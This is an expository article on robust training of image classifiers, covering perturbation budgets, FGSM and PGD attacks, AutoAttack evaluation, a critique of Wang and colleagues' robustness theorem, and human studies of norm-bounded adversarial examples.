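# Stability, adversarial and Siamese training: the losses and perturbation pairs used to learn robust features

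## Classifiers, feature extractors and pairs of inputs

Stability training, adversarial training and Siamese training are methods for making neural networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Each method pairs every training picture x with a nearly identical picture x', and the training objective penalises some difference between what the network computes for x and for x'. Researchers developed these methods for image classification, where a network takes in pixel values and returns a category, and much of the evidence about them still comes from that field.

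These small changes can arise without anyone intending to fool the network. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames of a fox that a person could not tell apart. A leading classifier of the time scored "fox" at 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. JPEG compression, resizing and cropping caused similar problems. Most later research, though, has studied changes designed to make the network fail.

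### The two parts of a classifier

In *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale. Each image is a list of 784 numbers. The first layer computes 800 different weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant to each and sets negative results to zero. The second layer does the same with the first layer's output, producing another 800 numbers. The last layer computes ten scores $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$, one per digit, and the softmax function $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

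We can split the network just before its last layer. Everything before the split is the feature extractor g, and its output g(x), here 800 numbers, is the feature vector of the image x. The last layer is the classification head c, so the whole classifier is f(x) = c(g(x)). The head is usually small and simple. In the digit network it holds about 8,000 of the nearly 1.3 million adjustable numbers, and each of its scores is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, split deep networks at the same place and present theorems stating that a classifier's robustness depends on g and hardly ever on c.

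The split between g and c matters more in practice now than it did in 2016, because developers now train one large vision model on a huge collection of images and reuse it for many tasks. They often use the model as a g without a fixed c, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) calls an embedding extractor. If that g is unstable, every head that uses it receives unstable input.

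### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who credit the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

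Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. For an image x with correct label y, an attack looks for a perturbation δ such that

$$\arg\max_k\, p_k(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The left-hand condition requires the network's top class to be wrong, and the right-hand one limits the size of the change to ε, the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on how size is measured, usually with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Normally x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value inside the permitted range, and *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this restriction in its definition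 of the allowed set.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by at most eight of the original steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. Every value in the image can change at once, some up and others down.

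Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes of animals and vehicles, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so each image has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, whereas the usual L2 budget for these images is 0.5. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 shifts each value by a little over 2/255, but an attacker can instead shift a single value by half its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the settings of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and the L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

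### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed. In their experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

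A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, and for years the people who proposed a defence also chose and tuned the attack that tested it. To make testing more reliable, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the network's gradient; these versions adjust their step size automatically. The other two are FAB, which also has full access to the network, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only submits images and reads the outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in almost every case, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.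 The results reported for these methods between 2014 and 2016 predate AutoAttack, which is a reason to read them with care.

AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard's 8/255 track, clean accuracy averaged 87.49% and robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* also reports that the models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training. Small networks remain well below the most robust model. With ResNet-18, a common small architecture, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast form of adversarial training.

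At this budget, 100% accuracy is probably the wrong target, because the L-infinity limit is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would still give x' the same label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model. They estimate that roughly 10% of such images no longer fit their original label, and that people score about 90% on them. The study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but some of the "errors" a robust network makes at 8/255 are on images whose original label is no longer correct.

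### Three ways to measure a disagreement

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the weights. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the network assigns probability $p_y$ to the correct class, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, which is 0.11 when $p_y = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $p_y = 0.01$.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions:

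$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and its value can change if they are swapped. Suppose a network classifies pictures as "3" or "8", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for a picture x, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the copy x'. The divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.23, and from the second to the first it is 0.31. Cross-entropy also has a form for two distributions, $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on p.

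A loss that compares the prediction on x' with the prediction on x, rather than with the label, measures only whether the two predictions agree. If the picture shows a 3, the label loss on x' is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. A worse network might make the same prediction on x and x', giving "3" a probability of only 0.1. Its label loss on x' is 2.3, but its KL divergence is zero because the two wrong predictions agree. A method that uses a prediction-consistency loss therefore needs another part of the objective to reward correct predictions.

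The remaining option is to compare feature vectors, usually by the Euclidean distance $\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2$ or its square. This uses neither the label nor the head c. It is stricter than a prediction-consistency loss in one respect, because it also penalises feature changes that leave the scores unchanged. The head of the digit network maps 800 features to ten scores, so the features can move in at least 790 independent directions without affecting the scores.

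When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving a gradient attack with no gradient to use. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made the attack work again. This is a case of gradient masking, in which an attack fails although harmful perturbations still exist, and it matters when testing any of these methods.

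### The shared objective and the six methods

Zheng and colleagues write their training objective as a sum, and with small adjustments the same sum covers the whole family:

$$L(x,x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{pair}}(x,x').$$

Here $L_0$ is the task loss, which for a classifier is the cross-entropy between the prediction on x and the true label. $L_{\text{pair}}$ is the loss on the pair, and α sets its weight relative to $L_0$. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. If α is very large, the easiest way to minimize a consistency or feature loss is to produce the same output for every image, which makes the network perfectly stable but useless.

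The pair loss in the formula above needs y as an extra input when it compares x' with the label. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and perturbed images equally, which is the same formula with α = 1, up to a constant factor. The formulation that Zhao and colleagues describe as common in recent work omits the clean term and trains only on the perturbed image. For Siamese training, Wang and colleagues write down only the feature distance, without a task loss, so something else has to separate the classes.

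The remaining choices are how to make x' and what to compare. A random perturbation comes from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, that does not depend on the network. An adversarial perturbation comes from using the network's gradients to search for a change that raises some loss as much as the budget allows. These two kinds of perturbation and the three comparisons described above give six combinations.

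| What the pair loss compares | Random x' | Adversarial x' |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on x' with the true label | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
| Predictions on x and on x' | Stability training | Virtual adversarial training |
| Feature vectors g(x) and g(x') | Siamese training | Manifold regularised networks |

The grid rearranges a comparison table by Wang and colleagues, which lists each method's perturbation, its loss and the layer to which the loss applies. Their table has no entry for noise augmentation, which means adding noise to training images and keeping their labels. It is included here to complete the grid. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on randomly perturbed digits as a control for adversarial training. For manifold regularised networks, Wang and colleagues describe the perturbation as Gaussian noise in their text but as adversarial in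 their table. The table is correct, because the formula that Lee and colleagues give for x' moves the image along the gradient of the label loss.

Adversarial training became practical at the end of 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues found a one-step way to make adversarial examples. In 2015, virtual adversarial training removed the need for labels, and manifold regularised networks moved the comparison to the features. A group at Google introduced stability training in April 2016 with image search in mind, and Wang and colleagues added Siamese training later that year.

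Methods in neighbouring cells of the grid are closely related. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) show that replacing only the KL divergence term in their objective with the log-probability of the true label on an adversarial x' turns it into adversarial training. They also ran a control with the KL term and a perturbation in a random direction, which is essentially stability training, nine months before the paper that introduced that name. Stability training also extends beyond its own cell. For image search, where the output is a feature vector rather than a class prediction, Zheng and colleagues penalised the Euclidean distance between the features of x and of a noisy copy, which is the pair loss that Wang and colleagues would call Siamese. The labels in the grid therefore refer to each method as its inventors applied it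 to classification.

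## Does keeping features close make a classifier robust?

The losses in the bottom row of the grid compare g(x) with g(x'). The case for them rests on Wang and colleagues' claim that a classifier resists adversarial examples exactly when its feature extractor places similar inputs close together, and that the classification head hardly matters. If so, a loss on feature distances would target the cause of robustness directly, and losses on labels or predictions would be indirect substitutes. But their proof has gaps, and one half of the main theorem is false. A weaker result does hold, and it is more useful in practice because it gives the actual distance that the features can move.

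### The argument from the oracle's features

To define "similar", Wang and colleagues introduce an oracle, a process that always gives the correct label for a task. The oracle is a person when the task is labelling photographs, and it can be a sandbox when the task is detecting malicious PDF files. A sandbox is an isolated virtual machine that opens the file and records its behaviour. It is reliable but slow, so a trained classifier is still useful.

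The oracle has the same two parts as the network: a feature extractor $g_o$ and a simple decision step $c_o$, so that its label is $f_o(x)=c_o(g_o(x))$. For human vision, Wang and colleagues lean on neuroscience research that describes the visual system as a series of re-representations followed by a simple decision. Each feature space comes with a distance. Write $d(x,x')$ for the distance between the network's two feature vectors and $d_o(x,x')$ for the distance between the oracle's. An adversarial example for x is then an input x' with

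$$f(x')\neq f(x),\qquad f_o(x')=f_o(x),\qquad d_o(x,x')<\delta_o .$$

The number of changed pixels doesn't appear anywhere in this definition. Only the oracle's view of the change counts.

A classifier is strong-robust if such examples almost never occur. Formally, for a small tolerance η,

$$P\big(f(x)=f(x')\;\big|\;f_o(x)=f_o(x'),\; d_o(x,x')<\delta_o\big) > 1-\eta .$$

Taken literally, this condition is a probability over pairs, and an ordinary network might well satisfy it because random changes to an input rarely change the label. The theorems require the stricter reading, in which practically no similar pair gets two different labels.

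One assumption connects features to labels. Wang and colleagues assume that the classifier is "continuous almost everywhere", by which they mean that two inputs whose feature vectors lie within some distance δ of each other get the same label, apart from exceptions of probability zero. Their main theorem is that such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if

$$d_o(x,x')<\delta_o \;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x')<\delta \quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

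The condition requires that whenever two inputs are close for the oracle, their feature vectors in the network are close too. Wang and colleagues call the network's topology "finer" than the oracle's in this case, which is the opposite of the term's usual meaning and of the definition in their own appendix. A finer topology distinguishes more points, but this condition requires the network to distinguish no more than the oracle does, so an extractor that maps every image to the same vector satisfies it.

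Two corollaries follow, both for distances that come from norms. If the network uses all of the oracle's features and at least one more, it is not strong-robust, even if it is accurate. If it uses exactly the oracle's features, it is strong-robust, whichever norms measure the distances. A network that lacks some of the oracle's features and adds none is robust but inaccurate. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first corollary with a spam filter that counts words in a font too small for the reader to see. They also cite two PDF-malware classifiers that relied on superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section. A genetic search evaded both classifiers every time.

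From all this they conclude that g decides whether a classifier is strong-robust and c does not.

### Gaps in the proof

The "only if" half is wrong. To prove it, Wang and colleagues take two similar inputs whose feature vectors are more than δ apart and infer that their labels must differ. This doesn't follow from their continuity assumption, which implies that nearby feature vectors share a label but also allows distant ones to share a label.

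In a small counterexample, g outputs two numbers, a and b, and the oracle assigns the class by the sign of a alone. The network's head does the same and gives b a weight of zero. Changing b from 0 to 100 moves the feature vector a long way but makes no difference to the oracle, so the theorem's condition fails. Because b is an unneeded feature, the first corollary implies that the network is fragile, yet it returns the oracle's label on every input. Another counterexample is the constant classifier, which puts everything in class 1. Wang and colleagues mention that it is strong-robust and useless, and it can be built by attaching a constant head to any g, however erratic.

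In a deep network, a feature with zero weight in the head is still part of g, because Wang and colleagues define g as everything before the last layer. Excluding such features would make g depend on the head. Real heads also give zero weight to many directions, at least 790 in the digit network. An unneeded feature does harm when the head gives it weight and an attacker can move it far enough without changing the oracle's label, as in the spam and PDF classifiers.

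The "if" half holds, but its continuity assumption is stronger than the name suggests. In the paper's definition, each input has its own δ, which can shrink towards zero near the decision boundary, but the theorem uses a single δ for all inputs. Suppose images are spread evenly along one feature that runs from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5. Every image except one at exactly 0.5 is some distance from the boundary, so the definition holds. But for any fixed δ, some pairs closer than δ lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A single δ exists only if the boundary runs through an empty gap between the classes, and the head determines where the boundary runs. The assumption therefore already includes the head's contribution, so it is circular to conclude that the head contributes nothing.

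Wang and colleagues come across this problem in an appendix, where they give the network and the oracle identical features but draw the network's boundary badly. On ten sample points, they find that 60% of the similar pairs get different labels. They treat this as a rare exception among well-trained classifiers. They also infer that a continuous classifier must be either strong-robust or fragile almost everywhere, but the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard withstands AutoAttack on about three quarters of the test images.

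The most fundamental problem is that topology concerns only what happens as changes shrink towards zero. Nobody has a formula for human similarity, so Wang and colleagues, like most researchers, use a norm on the pixels for $d_o$. The topological condition then requires only that we can make the feature movement as small as we like by making the pixel change small enough, which means that g is continuous. Every standard network is continuous, because weighted sums are continuous and so is setting negative numbers to zero, so all of them would count as robust by this test. Yet on the CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues used, a one-step attack that shifted each value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale cut accuracy from 93.95% to 20.92%.

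They explain why in their appendix, where they bound the change in a network's output by W times the change in its input. W is at most a product of one factor per layer, so if each of ten layers can double a difference, W can be as large as 1,024. To guarantee that the output changes by less than 1, we would then have to keep the input change below about 0.001, but the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Continuity alone doesn't make the network robust, because robustness depends on how much the features move for an input change of a given size.

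### How far the features can move

For a linear head we can work out the permitted movement. Let class k have the score $z_k = w_k\cdot g(x) + b_k$, and suppose the network classifies x correctly as y, so that $z_y$ is the highest score. If the perturbed copy moves the feature vector by $v = g(x')-g(x)$, the lead of y over class k becomes

$$(z_y - z_k) + (w_y - w_k)\cdot v .$$

For a movement of a given length, the second term does most damage when v points directly against $w_y-w_k$, and it then equals $-\|w_y-w_k\|_2\,\|v\|_2$. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So y stays ahead of every other class as long as

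$$\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{k\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from g(x) to the nearest decision boundary, or the feature margin for short. (A class whose weights equal those of y can never catch up, so it drops out of the minimum.)

This condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because it assumes the features move in the worst direction, and they may move in another. For example, suppose a network tells "3" from "8" using two features, a and b, where the score of "3" is 3a − 4b and the score of "8" is always zero. The difference between the two weight vectors is (3, −4), which has length 5. An image with features (3, 1) has a lead of 5, so its feature margin is 5/5 = 1.

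| Image | Features (a, b) | Distance moved | Lead of "3" over "8" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| First copy | (11, 7) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Second copy | (2.34, 1.88) | 1.1 | −0.5 | 8 |

The first copy moves ten times the margin parallel to the boundary and keeps its predicted label. The second moves 1.1 directly toward the boundary, and its label flips. The head gives weight to both features, so this differs from the zero-weight case. A loss on the squared feature distance would be 100 for the first copy and 1.21 for the second, even though only the second changes the label.

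Feature distances also mean little until we know the scale of the head's weights. If we divide every feature by 1,000 and multiply the head's weights by 1,000, every score stays the same, so the classifier is no more robust. A feature-distance loss still falls, because all feature distances are a thousandth of what they were, but the margin has shrunk by the same factor. We should therefore measure how far features move relative to the margin.

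Turning this into a guarantee about images also requires a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the features never move more than L times the L2 size of the input change. The label then stays the same under every input change smaller than the feature margin divided by L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have such a limit, gives the certified radius for a whole network as the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the argument to other norms, and for L-infinity the √2 becomes 2. A large lead does not guarantee robustness by itself. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a standard network can have a much larger lead than a Lipschitz-limited one and lose it under a much smaller input change.

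So the head matters. With g fixed, changing the score of "3" in the example to 3a − 4b − 4.9 leaves the original image classified as a 3 but cuts its margin from 1 to 0.02. The claim that g decides robustness is still partly right, because no head can make up for a bad enough g. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat, within the budget, until its feature vector equals that of some ordinary picture of a dog. Any head, linear or not, must then give the two pictures the same label and get one of them wrong. In that sense g limits how robust an accurate classifier can be, and the head determines how much of that robustness the classifier has.

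### A norm as a stand-in for the oracle

All of these methods measure the perturbation budget with a norm, which is only a convenient substitute for the oracle's distance. To compute their robustness score, Wang and colleagues even assume that every change above a fixed threshold alters the oracle's label. Under that assumption, brightening a photograph of a cat by slightly more than the threshold would change the oracle's label, although the photograph would still show a cat.

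*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the property a good replacement for pixel norms would need. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any input x, every input that shares its label is closer to x than every input with a different label. Pixel norms fall far short of this. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible. Constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance and one labelled picture from each class, we could classify any new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

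No budget is right when the distance is misaligned. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A budget below ε\* leaves out larger changes that are harmless, while a budget above it trains the network to keep the old label on some inputs whose true label has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called inputs whose true label changes while the network's output stays the same invariance-based adversarial examples. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes the same problem and concludes that perfect robust accuracy under a norm may be both impossible and undesirable.

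Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a change within the budget leads people to give an image a new label. They used MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and researchers commonly use budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The algorithm succeeded on 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The hand-made changes at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

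On the images that people relabeled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. Those percentages come from a small set of images. But agreement with people also fell as Tramèr and colleagues raised the training budget, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that norm-robust networks do worse on such images than undefended ones.

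A 2019 defence came with a valid proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, as intended, but its labels matched the ones people gave for only 63% of those examples and for 12% of the hand-made ones.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so a classifier can get many of them right using crude features. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in this dataset and remains predictive under perturbations of 0.4, although it presumably has very little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

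Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off and reduced it. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised their network's accuracy on perturbed digits from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on the hand-made examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79.0% on the perturbed digits and 71.0% on the hand-made examples. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, and the combined training needed human labels for 500 examples. When they retrained an ordinary network with labels from the generating algorithm instead, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, and they concluded that the algorithm does not determine the labels correctly.

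A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is roughly ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. At the smaller size, the norm is a much better, though still imperfect, guide to whether people still see the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network and judged 727 of them invalid. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but most of its failures were on valid images.

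People can often see perturbations of this size. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified images perturbed by 8/255 more than 80% of the time. But a visible perturbation doesn't make the label "horse" wrong unless people can no longer see a horse in the picture.

A learned distance could replace the pixel norm. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) cites evidence that distances between the features of large pretrained models, such as the image-and-text model CLIP, fit human judgments of similarity well, while pixel norms do not. But these distances come from neural networks and have adversarial examples too. The paper addresses this by starting from a CLIP model that is already robust, so the distance meant to define robustness now depends on a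 robust network.

The condition of Wang and colleagues requires similar pictures to have close features but does not require different pictures to have distant ones, so even a perfect distance measure would leave a large part of the problem open. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an ImageNet classifier that they could run backwards. They combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining output values of another and computed the image that would produce this combination. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard network called VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%, and a gradient-based version of the attack exposed the same failure in an ordinary 152-layer network.

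Robust training may help here, even though it makes matters worse inside the norm ball. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which it was hard to find two pictures of different classes with nearly equal scores in a robust network. Salvatore and colleagues also found related evidence on CIFAR-10. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident in a class, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. The images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. A few of the images from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer. Some of the drop in dimensions may only reflect lower confidence, since robust networks are typically 60–70% confident on test images that they classify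 correctly, so 90% is harder for them to reach.

Outside the norm ball, robust networks still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked ten people per picture to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used in these pairs matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because one classifier in each pair always matched the person's choice, but none of the four did much better than the others. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in creating the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the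 time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

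## Random and adversarial perturbations as ways to make the pair

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so an image has up to $17^{3072}$ possible copies x'. A training step normally uses one of them. Random noise gives a typical copy, while an attack searches for one with close to the highest loss. Normally trained networks classify typical copies about as well as the originals but misclassify most of the copies that attacks find, a far larger difference than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests.

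### Random noise

Gaussian noise changes each input value separately. For the value $x_k$, we draw a number $\xi_k$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and set

$$x'_k = x_k + \xi_k .$$

Zheng and colleagues draw new noise for every image at every training step and use the same σ for all pixels. They tried values of σ between 0.01 and 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They use noise rather than training directly on distortions such as JPEG compression because, they argue, robustness to one kind of distortion doesn't carry over to others.

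Gaussian noise doesn't fit an L-infinity budget because a normal distribution has no hard limit, and about a third of the values move by more than σ. The L2 length of the whole perturbation is much more predictable. For an image with n values, it is close to σ√n because the squares of thousands of independent numbers average out. At σ = 0.06, the noise strength in an example from Zheng and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image would move by about 3.3, more than six times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

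Wang and colleagues tested networks with random signs instead. For each input value, they independently add or subtract a fixed amount ε with equal probability. Every value changes by exactly ε, as it does in the fast gradient sign method described next. This makes random signs the better control for this attack, because the two perturbations have the same size in every norm and differ only in their signs.

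### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The network first processes x, and we compute the label loss L. Backpropagation, which normally finds how the loss depends on each weight, can also find how it depends on each input value. FGSM keeps only the signs of these derivatives:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

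At a budget of 8/255, a red value of 100 becomes 108 if raising it increases the loss, and 92 if lowering it does.

Keeping only the sign of each derivative and discarding its size is the best choice under an L-infinity budget. Near x, the loss changes by approximately $\sum_i (\partial L/\partial x_i)\,\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can vary independently between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every value moves the full distance in the direction that increases the loss. An L2 budget limits the total length of the step, so moving one value further leaves less room for the others, and the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε.

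FGSM finds the true worst case if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed box, as it is for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes within the box, so a single large step can miss the worst case.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training. It starts from a random point in the box around x and repeats

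$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget this simply means clipping each value. Take the red value of 100 again, which must stay between 92 and 108, and suppose the random start puts it at 105. A step of 2 moves it to 107, and the next would take it to 109, so the projection cuts it back to 108. If the derivative then changes sign, the value returns to 106. FGSM has no chance to make such a correction. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks a perturbation that is too long to length ε and keeps its direction.

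On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. More steps make the attack stronger. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

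PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss even though another copy in the box has a higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they studied, but it fails under gradient masking. One example is a CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein broke by rescaling the class scores.

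### What each generator costs

Training time depends mostly on how often the network processes a batch of images. In the table below, a pass means one forward run through the network and one backward run to compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per step.

| How we make x' | Passes to make x' | Total when training on x' alone | Total when training on x and x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise or random signs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
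| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 41 | 42 |

Generating noise takes very little computation, but computing a loss that compares x with x' still requires running the network on both. Zheng and colleagues considered even this extra computation significant. They therefore trained on the task loss alone at first, and used the noisy copies only to fine-tune the last fully connected layers.

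Adversarial perturbations take more compute than random noise because x' depends on the current weights. Noise drawn earlier in training still works, but an adversarial example made for an earlier version of the network may no longer fool it, so each training step has to run the attack again. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) equate one FGSM epoch with two ordinary epochs and describe N-step PGD as about N times slower than ordinary training. Counting the weight update as well makes it about N + 1 times slower.

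Some of this work is redundant, because one backward run can produce the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together. A method called "free" adversarial training uses both. It updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time, repeats this several times on one batch, and cuts the number of epochs to match. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with all three methods, using the same techniques to speed up training, and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

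| Method | Training time | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 12.2 minutes | 46.06% |
| "Free" training | 20.9 minutes | 46.18% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 68.8 minutes | 50.69% |

They concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD. That is true when the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues originally reported for PGD, after about 80 hours of training. But the same speed-ups also help PGD training, and in the table it leads by more than four points.

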